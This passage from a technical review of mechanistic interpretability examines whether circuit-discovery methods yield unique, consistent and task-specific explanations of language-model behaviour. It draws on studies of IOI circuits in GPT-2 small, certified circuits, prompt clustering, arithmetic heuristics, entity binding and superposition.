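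The counting argument is strongest when few scores have to match. The proof uses one term per component, or 156 in GPT-2 small, and there are about 6 × 10⁴⁵ ways to choose 78 of them. Even if no contribution is larger than δ, the sums can still fall into 157 cells for each score that has to match. With one score per prompt, such as a logit difference, the argument guarantees a match on only about 20 prompts. Counting circuits of 1,000 edges, chosen from all 32,491, raises this to nearly 600. If the circuits have to match on each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, the argument doesn't guarantee a match even for one prompt, though matching circuits could still exist.

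An experiment with Edge Pruning suggests that the requirement also matters in practice. Chen and colleagues ran this method repeatedly with two objectives. One rewarded circuits only for doing the task, while the other, the method's original objective, rewarded them for matching the model's full next-token distribution.

| Task | Objective | Lowest overlap between two circuits | Edges in every circuit | Edges in any circuit |
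|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Do the task | 0.064 | 35 | 644 |
| IOI | Match the full distribution | 0.340 | 226 | 787 |
| Docstring | Do the task | 0.109 | 329 | 3,241 |
| Docstring | Match the full distribution | 0.344 | 1,570 | 5,512 |

The researchers think the stricter objective makes circuits look more consistent because it retains edges unrelated to the task. It may also exclude circuits that choose the right name by a method the model does not use. Accuracy on two names measures only which name ranks higher, so a circuit can be accurate while distorting the rest of the output. Still, an overlap of 0.34 is far lower than we would expect if there were a unique circuit.

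### Three edges through a negative name mover

Perhaps the rival circuits differ only at the edges of a small essential core. Chen and colleagues tested this by keeping just the 11 edges that recurred across runs. On their own, these edges chose the right name more than 90% of the time. An exhaustive search within them then found a circuit of three edges that was right 86.7% of the time:

embedding → first MLP block → value input of head 10.7 → output.

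Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers. In the intact model, it attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's logit, so it is strange to find it at the centre of a circuit that predicts "Mary".

The likely explanation is that the three edges supply nothing to the head's query or key, so the head should attend equally to every position. "John" occurs twice in the sentence and "Mary" once, so a head that suppresses whatever it attends to would suppress "John" more. This is an inference from the head's known behaviour and would need testing. If it is right, the three-edge circuit should have no clear preference when both names occur twice, whereas the full model still prefers the right name on more than three quarters of such prompts.

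If this is correct, the three-edge circuit does the task by counting names, using a head that has the opposite effect in the intact model. In that case, parts of GPT-2 small can be combined to solve IOI, but the intact model solves it differently.

Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are not an essential core. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This is puzzling because the three edges form a single path, so removing one should already break it.

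Removing all three edges from the IOI circuits found earlier lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%, about the same as guessing. When the researchers banned the three edges during the search, DiscoGP found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. They found accurate circuits without these edges only after splitting IOI into two tasks, according to whether the right name comes first or second in the sentence. But the split makes each task much easier. If the right name always comes first, a circuit can succeed by copying the first name, without detecting that the other one occurs twice. These circuits therefore don't show that GPT-2 small can do the original task without the three edges.

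### Whether the model uses both circuits

The two large IOI circuits raise a similar problem. Chen and colleagues say such circuits are already active when the model runs normally, unlike the backup heads that take over after damage. But their own removal test makes it hard to see the two circuits as independent mechanisms. Removing the first leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges intact, but accuracy still falls to 46.2%. Removing the second has almost the same effect. If the model had two separate ways to do the task, removing one should leave the other working.

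Both circuits may depend on the 96 edges they share. Alternatively, each may work only when the rest of the model is switched off. The accuracy test sets the contribution of every edge outside the circuit to zero, which never happens in normal operation. The search can therefore select any set of edges that gives the right answer under those conditions, even if those edges don't work together in the intact model. The results on Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, have the same limitation, and the circuits there were also less accurate, at about 80% on IOI.

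There is better evidence that models sometimes have parallel routes. In Wang and colleagues' account of IOI, the duplicate token heads and the induction heads both signal that "John" has occurred before, and several name movers copy "Mary". Dutta and colleagues (2024), cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found several pathways in a larger model, Llama-2 7B, that write the answer at the same time, each drawing on a different part of the text. But parallel routes that are all active can belong to one larger circuit. In that case, two searches that return different routes have each found part of the circuit, and their results don't conflict.

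### Different edges and the same computation

Two different lists of edges can also describe the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a task that required copying a word from earlier in a sequence. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges found for one kind of prompt appeared in all three repeated searches. Even so, each circuit did about as well on the prompts from another search as on its own.

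The researchers also compared circuits from five sets of prompts that differed in how common their words were. In the largest model, the edges that appeared for all five sets recovered only 14% of a full circuit's accuracy. Edges that appeared for at least three sets recovered nearly all of it, as they did in every model except the smallest. Previous token heads and induction heads, which usually carry out copying, were strongly represented among the edges common to all five sets. These results suggest that Chen and colleagues may have missed a common mechanism by keeping only the edges that appeared in every run, because keeping those that appear in most runs allows for small differences between circuits.

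But equal accuracy does not guarantee the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published code. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. Agreement on which prompts the circuits got right was barely above chance. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 means two circuits agree no more often than their accuracies alone would predict and 1 means they always agree.

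Many of these circuits were barely better than guessing, so some disagreement is expected. About a third had just ten edges, and the smallest were right about 51% of the time. But kappa never rose above 0.047 at any size, even where accuracy reached 95%. At that accuracy, two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on 90.5% of prompts, close to the 92% Mahale observed.

The same arithmetic weakens one piece of evidence from Bayat Makou and colleagues, who report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples in the four larger models. Given the circuits' average accuracies of 88–96%, unrelated errors would produce agreement of about 79–92%. Their other results, on transfer and on the heads involved, don't depend on the agreement rates. A low kappa also doesn't prove that accurate circuits work differently, since a few errors may come from ablation noise on prompts where the model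 only slightly favored one answer. Mahale studied only one model and one task.

The differences could still matter to someone reading a report on a model. Mahale classified each circuit by whether its components were mostly in early, middle or late layers. About 48% of the circuits were classified as early and 44% as late. Comparing only circuits of equal size reduced the disagreement, but 27% of pairs still differed in classification, compared with 38% for random circuits.

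### Circuits with a stability guarantee

If the trouble comes from the sample of prompts, a search can keep only the edges that survive changes to it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with a procedure that works with any discovery method:

1. Delete each prompt at random with a fixed probability *p*, and run the discovery method on those that remain. Repeat this 1,000 times.
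2. For each edge, estimate how often the method selects it.
3. Include the edge if it is selected with probability greater than a threshold τ, and exclude it if it is left out with probability greater than τ. Otherwise make no decision, which in practice leaves the edge out.

With 99.9% confidence, every definite decision then stays the same under any combination of up to *r* additions, deletions or replacements of prompts, where

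*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*, rounded down.

With τ = 0.95 and *p* = 0.6, *r* is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to just one prompt. Raising *r* to 59 at the same threshold requires deleting 99% of the prompts in each run, which is feasible only with a large dataset.

In GPT-2 small, with EAP-IG as the discovery method, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with fewer edges. The IOI circuit shrank from 30% of the model's edges to 12.9%, and the Greater-Than circuit from 4% to 1%. This is good evidence that many edges in ordinary circuits are included only because of the particular examples sampled. But the certified IOI circuit is still very large, at about 4,200 edges, and Anani and colleagues have not yet tested the method on larger language models.

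The guarantee covers changes to the prompts but not to the ablation, the metric or the discovery method, so two methods could produce different certified circuits. Voting could also leave both of two interchangeable edges out of the certified circuit. If a search chose one edge on half the samples and the other on the rest, neither would reach the threshold.

### Whether one valid circuit is enough

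Some researchers doubt that an explanation has to be unique. Chen and colleagues still regard each discovered circuit as meaningful, but as one of many ways to produce the behaviour. In their study of tiny networks, Méloux and colleagues describe the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the model. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a system in different terms but make identical predictions.

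The comparison holds only when the rival explanations make the same predictions. Two circuits that predict the same outputs for one set of prompts may predict different outputs for other prompts or after an intervention. The three-edge circuit predicts GPT-2 small's choice of name fairly well, and it implies that head 10.7 helps the model choose "Mary". But Wang and colleagues found that patching this head in the intact model raises the logit difference, so someone who disabled it to weaken the behaviour would strengthen it instead.

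## Whether one task means one mechanism

The rival circuits in the previous section came from the same kind of prompt. A standard search returns one circuit for the whole dataset, which causes a different problem if the model handles some of a task's prompts one way and the rest another.

### Averaging over examples

Attribution methods score every edge on every prompt, average each edge's scores over the dataset, and keep the edges with the largest averages, usually just enough to reach a faithfulness of about 0.8. Rai and colleagues point out that averaging treats every prompt as an instance of the same computation. The procedure doesn't check whether this is true, and it can return only one circuit even if the model uses different circuits for different prompts.

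Suppose a model handles 100 prompts by three mechanisms, and five of its edges have these invented scores:

| Edge | 55 prompts (mechanism 1) | 40 prompts (mechanism 2) | 5 prompts (mechanism 3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| B | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| E | 0.8 | −1.1 | 0 | 0.00 |

A search that keeps three edges returns A, B and D, although no prompt depends on both A and B. It keeps D, which matters little on any prompt, instead of C, which is essential on five. Dropping C would barely lower the average faithfulness, because it affects only 5% of the data.

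Edge E drops out because its positive and negative scores cancel. Averaging absolute values would give it 0.88, the highest score, but would still merge A with B and lose C. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes the same cancellation within a single prompt when a method sums a component's scores over all token positions.

### Two tasks in one circuit

To see whether real searches merge mechanisms, Rai and colleagues mixed prompts from two tasks in equal numbers. One mixture combined sums such as "10 + 50 =" with entity-binding prompts, which list the object in each of several lettered boxes, after which the model must name the object in one of them. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept the top 5% of edges, and measured faithfulness on new prompts from each task.

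| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The single-task circuits are nearly useless on each other's task, and the arithmetic circuit does worse on entity binding than no circuit. Yet the mixed circuit, with the same number of edges, does at least as well as each single-task circuit does on its own task. The mixed circuit mostly combines parts of the other two, with about 28% of its edges appearing in both, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

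The mixed circuit contains only 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges but is just as faithful on arithmetic. The other 57% must either contribute little or have substitutes in the mixed circuit. A circuit with 5% of the model's edges can therefore contain two mechanisms, and readers can't tell from the faithfulness score that both are there.

The researchers tested ten mixtures with EAP-IG across three models, and all ten showed the same pattern. Patching each edge individually, which was feasible only for one pair of tasks in GPT-2 small, gave a similar result. With plain EAP, two of nine mixtures did not show the pattern. In one of these, the circuit for arithmetic and entity binding scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding, so a search can also find a circuit that does much better on one task than the other.

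A circuit search can recover a mechanism that fewer than half of the prompts use. When the researchers varied the proportions of IOI prompts and repeated sequences in GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of a dedicated IOI circuit when IOI made up 30% of the prompts, and equal faithfulness at 40%. They expect searches to recover a mechanism less completely when only a few examples use it.

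### Variants of one task

A more practical concern than mixing sums and boxes is a dataset that looks uniform to the person who wrote it but may involve more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues therefore wrote 32 variants of their four tasks and paired variants that differed in one respect. For example, one IOI variant replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y", and others had three people instead of two. Eight entity-binding variants used the same list of eight boxes, but each asked about a different position.

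For each pair, the researchers found a circuit on each variant and tested it on the other. They counted a transfer as a failure if

(faithfulness of the target variant's own circuit) − (faithfulness of the transferred circuit)

was larger than the variation they got by resampling the test prompts, which was typically about 0.06. The results for all three models combined were:

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
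|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence that one task can involve different mechanisms. Three of them, one in each model, come from changing names to letters. In GPT-2 small, the names circuit scored 0.56 on letter prompts, while the letter circuit scored 0.83. On name prompts, the letter circuit scored 0.60 and the names circuit scored 0.73.

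Other failures are narrow. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the eighth box had a faithfulness of 0.92 on questions about the fourth box, compared with 0.98 for the fourth box's own circuit. This shortfall exceeded the noise threshold by less than 0.01. A circuit with the lower score would normally be considered a good explanation.

### When only one circuit transfers

Rai and colleagues suggest that, in the 86 pairs in the middle column, one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or the two mechanisms may be distinct but partly overlap. If the first is true, the model has a shared mechanism and adds to it for harder prompts. The larger circuit would then work on both variants and the smaller one would fail on the harder variant, even without a second mechanism.

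*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an example of such additions in GPT-2 small. The circuits for prompts that repeat the right person's name reuse all the heads of the original IOI circuit and most of its edges. The edge overlap was 92% with one extra mention of the name and 85% with two.

The edge overlaps that Rai and colleagues report also fit this reading. Pairs with one-way transfer had a median Jaccard overlap of 0.55, about the same as pairs that transferred both ways (0.54). Circuits found on two halves of the same variant's data overlapped by 0.58. Only pairs that transferred in neither direction had a noticeably lower overlap, at 0.45.

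Some of the asymmetry may come from the test. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on IOI prompts that mention the right person first scored 0.59 on those prompts and 0.52 on prompts that mention the right person second. The test counts this as a failure to transfer because the second variant's own circuit scored 0.85. But the first circuit did almost equally well on both variants, so it looks like a mediocre circuit for either rather than a circuit specific to the first.

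Successful transfers can also mislead, because the test penalizes a circuit only for falling short of the full model. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for lists of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 1.98 on lists of two. This means its preference for the right answer was almost twice the full model's, yet the transfer counts as a success. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior* traced a similar overshoot to the ablation. On prompts that mention "Mary" three times, the original IOI circuit had a logit difference of 3.17, compared with 1.23 for the full model. The circuit has no path from the extra mentions to the heads that detect repeated names, so ablating everything else removes the effect of the repetition that makes the prompt hard. The circuit therefore solves an easier problem than the full model does.

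For these reasons, the 86 one-way pairs are weak evidence for separate mechanisms. Transfer tests can still detect such mechanisms when a model has them. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Under one cue, the model had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, and under the other it had to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised pairing. In six models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The circuits for the two rules in these models differed in both edges and performance, whereas the circuits the researchers had found for common and rare words differed only in edges.

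### One circuit for each prompt

Another way to avoid averaging is to trace a circuit for every prompt separately. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco and colleagues, 2026) does this by asking why each attention head attends where it does. Before a head turns its scores into attention weights, its score for attending from "to" to "Mary" is

score = Σ σₖ · (x_to · uₖ) · (x_Mary · vₖ), summed over *k*,

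where x_to and x_Mary are the residual stream vectors at the two positions. The directions uₖ and vₖ come in pairs, each with a strength σₖ, and the researchers compute them from the head's query and key weights by singular value decomposition. A term is large and positive if the vector at "to" points along uₖ and the vector at "Mary" points along the matching vₖ. With invented values of σ = 2, 3 for the first product and 1.5 for the second, a term adds 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9 to the score.

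Because the residual stream is a sum, each term splits into contributions from earlier components. The researchers call what one component writes along one direction a signal. To trace a circuit, their method does the following:

1. Start from the heads that directly affect the answer, and list the signals that could have influenced where each one attends.
2. Estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention weight, using integrated gradients.
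3. Remove signals, starting with the largest contribution, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit.
4. Repeat the process for the heads that sent those signals.

The method needs only one ordinary run of the model on each prompt and no corrupted prompts. It does not trace what caused an MLP block to send a signal, so it too leaves the MLP blocks unexplained.

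The researchers traced IOI circuits for prompts with 15 different wordings and both orders of the names, then clustered the circuits by the signals they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, one for each order of the names, and wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of small clusters that matched the wording. So even for one task, the prompt differences that affect the circuit can vary between models.

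The two GPT-2 clusters use many of the same heads and signals, but name mover head 9.9 receives very different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an AI model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. When the right name comes first, this cue is unavailable, and head 9.9 relies on more general signals about parallel structure. Comparing only the components would miss this difference. The difference also weakens the previous section's argument from overlap, because two circuits can share an edge that carries different information in each.

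The descriptions are less certain. A language model wrote each one from the text on which the signal was strongest. A signal counted as interpretable if a judge model accepted its description significantly more often for such text than for random text. That was true of 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The standard is lenient, because a vague description can pass. Even so, at a rate of 63%, about 57 of the 154 edges in an average IOI circuit in GPT-2 small would have no usable description.

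### Several mechanisms on the same prompt

Separating prompts can only help if each prompt relies on one mechanism. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 3 8B does not rely on a single mechanism when it answers an arithmetic prompt. The circuit looked simple at the level of components. A few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP blocks in the middle and late layers produce the answer. The circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 over the four basic operations, but it did not show how the MLP blocks compute the answer.

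The researchers then looked at individual neurons in those blocks and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to answer correctly. Many of the neurons follow simple rules. On "226 − 68 =", for instance, one neuron is active because the answer, 158, lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls in a certain range. Each rule raises the correct answer's logit slightly, and together they are usually enough to make it the top answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

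The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types of rule, and tested the types by ablation. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. Accuracy did not fall further partly because the models also use other rules on every prompt. However, people defined the types in advance, so the classification may miss rules that are natural for the models but not for a person. The models also read a number such as 226 as a single token, and models that read digits separately may work differently.

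No division of the prompts would isolate these rules. If there were ten rules, each of which either applied to a prompt or didn't, they could combine in up to 1,024 ways, and neighbouring combinations would share most of their neurons. In the later experiments by Rai and colleagues, every pair of arithmetic variants transferred in at least one direction. This result is compatible with a bag of heuristics, because the edges in those experiments connect whole MLP blocks and cannot show which neurons inside a block are active.

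Entity binding also involves several mechanisms at once. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, separated them with pairs of prompts such as these:

- Original: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- Second prompt: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

They ran the model on the second prompt, saved the residual stream at the last position just before the model retrieves the answer, and inserted it into the run on the original. Three hypotheses about what that vector contains then predict three different answers:

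| Mechanism | What the inserted vector specifies | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair in the list | jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

The reflexive mechanism helps the model answer questions such as "Who loves tea?" Attention only carries information from earlier words to later ones, so the model cannot store "tea" at the position of "Tim", which comes before it, and needs another way to get from "tea" to "Tim". To check that the inserted vector held a pointer and not the answer itself, the researchers used a second prompt whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the original. The model did not answer "cod", which is consistent with its having received a pointer to a word that wasn't there. When the researchers made the same insertion one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer,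 the model did answer "cod".

In Gemma 2 2B, with lists of 20 pairs, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone for the first and last pairs. In the middle of the list it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many others were near misses, from pairs close to the right position. There the lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence. The researchers summarised the mixture in a formula for the score of the *i*th pair:

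score(*i*) = a bell curve centred on the positional mechanism's choice
+ a fixed amount if *i* is the lexical mechanism's choice
+ a fixed amount if *i* is the reflexive mechanism's choice.

The curve is wider for positions in the middle, and the two amounts depend on where in the list the mechanism's choice lies. On a scale where 1 means identical predictions, the formula matched the model's distribution over answers with a score of 0.95. An alternative that always picked the exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all the answers as equally likely. The bell curve alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item in the group the question was about, so part of the improvement comes from blurring the position. The same general pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

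These three mechanisms do not obviously explain the entity-binding results of Rai and colleagues. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuits for the first and last of the eight positions overlapped least, at 0.41, compared with 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions. If both positions rely on the positional mechanism, their circuits should be similar. The model may use different components to point to different positions, or it may process lists of eight differently from lists of 20.

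### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts first and then running an ordinary search on each group. To form the groups, they compute attribution scores for each prompt, keep the edges that account for 99% of the total, and cluster prompts with similar edges using a standard algorithm.

The clustering worked well on mixtures of whole tasks. In all three models, every cluster contained prompts from only one task, although the algorithm had no task labels. In GPT-2 small, each cluster's circuit was faithful mainly to prompts from its own task, while circuits from random groups of the same sizes were about equally faithful to both tasks.

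The results were weaker within a task. For the seven pairs of variants in which neither circuit transferred, the algorithm put most prompts from the two variants into different clusters. In four of the seven, different circuits clearly covered different variants, compared with two of seven for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. The researchers had also given the algorithm the number of variants. Without that number, it typically divided two or three variants into about ten clusters.

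The clustering depends on single-prompt attribution scores, which are noisy and vary between methods. A cluster might therefore reflect differences in wording that change the scores but not the mechanism. Testing each circuit on the other clusters' prompts is a useful check, subject to the problems with transfer described above. Tracing every prompt separately raises the same question about which differences matter. The researchers who did this for IOI also clustered their circuits and chose one representative from each cluster to interpret.

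Both approaches make interpretation more work. The mixture of two tasks in GPT-2 small produced seven clusters, each with its own circuit to explain. Prompts with letters instead of names were concentrated in two of these clusters, but only one of the two circuits was most faithful to such prompts. Someone also has to work out what the prompts in each cluster have in common. Rai and colleagues leave open what to do when people cannot describe a cluster, and how to decide which circuit applies to a new prompt.

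## Whether a component has a function that can be stated

Even when a circuit is faithful and its prompts share a mechanism, researchers still have to work out what each part does. Wang and colleagues could describe the name movers briefly as heads that copy the name they attend to. But they tested this label mainly on names in IOI sentences, and the same heads also run on every other input to GPT-2 small. If a head or MLP block does several unrelated jobs, finding it in a circuit gives little indication of which job matters there.

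### Three features in two dimensions

Many neurons in neural networks respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give a small example that stores three colours in two numbers:

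- red = (1, 0)
- green = (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The three directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. The network measures how much of a colour a vector contains by taking the vector's dot product with that colour's direction and setting any negative result to zero.

| Active colours | Stored vector | Red reading | Green reading | Blue reading |
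|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single colour comes back perfectly. Two colours interfere and come back at half strength, and all three cancel out. Different mixtures can also get the same vector, as happens with a dark red (one third red and nothing else) and a salmon (full red with two thirds each of green and blue). The scheme works only if the features are sparse, so that few are active at once.

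Suppose the two numbers are the activations of two neurons. The second neuron is at 0 for red, 0.87 for green and −0.87 for blue. A researcher who tested only red and green inputs would find that it responds to green but not red, and that setting it to zero cuts the green reading from 1 to 0.25. The researcher could reasonably label it a "green detector", even though it matters just as much for blue.

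*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. The researchers trained networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers caution that it is very unclear how far these results apply to real networks. But larger spaces have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

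### Heads and blocks with several jobs

The same pressure applies to whole components. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 dimensions for carrying information, and a component-level circuit treats the 3,072 neurons in each MLP block as a single node. In the arithmetic study by Nikankin and colleagues, about 1.5% of the neurons in each relevant layer were enough to produce the answers, so the rest of each block could serve other functions.

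Kissane and colleagues examined all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. For each head, they took the ten sparse-autoencoder features it seemed most responsible for writing and looked at the text on which those features were active. They estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles, which would leave at most about 14 with a single role. They judged this by eye, and the estimate depends on what counts as unrelated.

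A head with several roles can still be possible to describe. *Successor Heads* (2023) studies a head in Pythia-1.4B that helps the model continue ordered sequences, such as 16 followed by 17. The researchers sampled 128 passages of ordinary text and looked for places where the head helped predict the next token. They found four distinct kinds of behaviour and could describe each one. Someone who found this head in a circuit would still need to work out which of the four it was performing. Ablation would not settle this because, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out, it disrupts several of a head's functions at once.

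### Consistency and specificity

If components have many functions, the same ones should appear in the circuits of unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of the ARC science test. Their five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B.

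They argue that a circuit should be consistent, so that mostly the same parts recur across examples of a task, and specific, so that it differs from the circuits of unrelated tasks. They measured both properties as follows:

1. For each of 1,000 examples, score every part of the model and keep the top 10%.
2. Define the task's circuit as the parts that appear for at least half of the examples.
3. Measure consistency as the average share of an example's own circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
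4. On 200 new examples, set the task's circuit to zero and record the fall in accuracy. Do the same with the circuits of the other five tasks.

The specificity gap is then

(fall from removing the task's own circuit) − (average fall from removing another task's circuit).

A gap near zero means that performance on a task drops about as much when another task's circuit is removed as when its own is. The researchers ran the procedure twice, once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts and once with individual MLP neurons. They also compared each circuit with an equally large random set of the same type of parts.

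| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (points of accuracy) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Extra damage compared with a random set (share of original accuracy) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Component circuits recur across examples of a task but are barely specific to that task. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 700 components, an example's circuit contains 70, and at the median recurrence rate about 62 of those would also belong to the task's circuit. By contrast, removing a neuron circuit hurts its own task far more than other tasks, but the neurons that recur make up only a small part of those each example uses. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave similar results.

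Sparse-autoencoder features, which researchers often hope will be easier to interpret than neurons, showed the same trade-off. In Gemma-2-2B, the only model where Li and Subramani tried them, average consistency was 17.3% for features, compared with 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% on every task for components. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. The only clear advantage of the feature circuits was that they were smaller, with an average of 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons in the neuron circuits.

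### What the shared components are

EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared, on average, 56% of the components that appeared in either circuit. When EAP-IG and RelP were applied to the same task, their circuits shared 23%. Changing the method therefore altered the circuit more than changing the task did, so it is risky to treat the overlap between tasks as a direct measurement of the model.

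Most of the components shared across tasks are MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Each Gemma model has only 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit for one example has 24 components, so the search returned nearly every MLP block regardless of the prompt. The Gemma circuits for Boolean logic and IOI were identical.

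This makes the component results less surprising. A circuit that contains almost all the MLP blocks will be consistent across examples, and setting that many blocks to zero would probably break the model on any task. Heads made up a larger share of the Llama and Qwen circuits, and the gap was still close to zero. But the average circuit in Llama-3.2-3B contained 17 to 28 of the model's 28 MLP blocks, depending on the task. Removing those blocks along with the heads cannot show whether the heads are specific to a task.

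Li and Subramani partly addressed this by separating the components that two tasks shared from those exclusive to one, using only components that appeared for every example. For most tasks, removing the exclusive components harmed the other tasks about as much as their own, or more. Addition was the exception, as removing its exclusive components eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Component circuits can therefore contain parts that are fairly specific to one task.

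The attention patterns of the three shared heads in Llama-3.2-3B are easy to describe. One head mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern called an attention sink, which may mean the head is largely idle. Another attends to whatever the task is about, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition, 47% on the true and false values in Boolean logic, and 47% on the names in IOI. The third divides its attention between the start of the text and the prompt, and favours the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. These patterns suggest general-purpose roles, but the researchers did not test what the heads output, and they left the 14 MLP blocks for future work.

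### A role that carries over to another task

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) provides stronger evidence for general roles. It compares IOI with a task about coloured objects in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small. A typical prompt for the coloured-objects task lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. Both tasks require the model to choose one of several words in the prompt and copy it.

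Using path patching, the researchers found 32 heads across the two circuits, 25 of them in both. On the colour task, some heads detect that "pencil" has occurred before, and mover heads, largely the same ones as in IOI, copy a colour to the output. The circuits differ in which heads steer the movers. In IOI, the S-inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name. On the colour task, three "content gatherer" heads bring information about the object in question to the final position and steer the movers towards its colour. When the researchers blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give. Blocking random heads from the same layers left it at about 50%.

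The model's accuracy on the colour task was initially only 49.6%. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, and patching them slightly improved the logit difference. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if these heads suppress whatever they attend to, pointing them at the wrong colours should help. They forced the three inhibition heads and a negative mover head to divide their attention between the two wrong colours.

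| Heads redirected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The change introduced no new errors. After the researchers redirected the inhibition heads, the movers attended less to the wrong colours, and their contributions to the right answer roughly tripled. A role worked out from sentences about names predicted what the heads would do in a task without names, which a list of important heads could not have done. But the researchers had to supply the wrong colours themselves. The experiment shows what the inhibition heads do when they attend to the right places, which they don't do on this task in the unmodified model.

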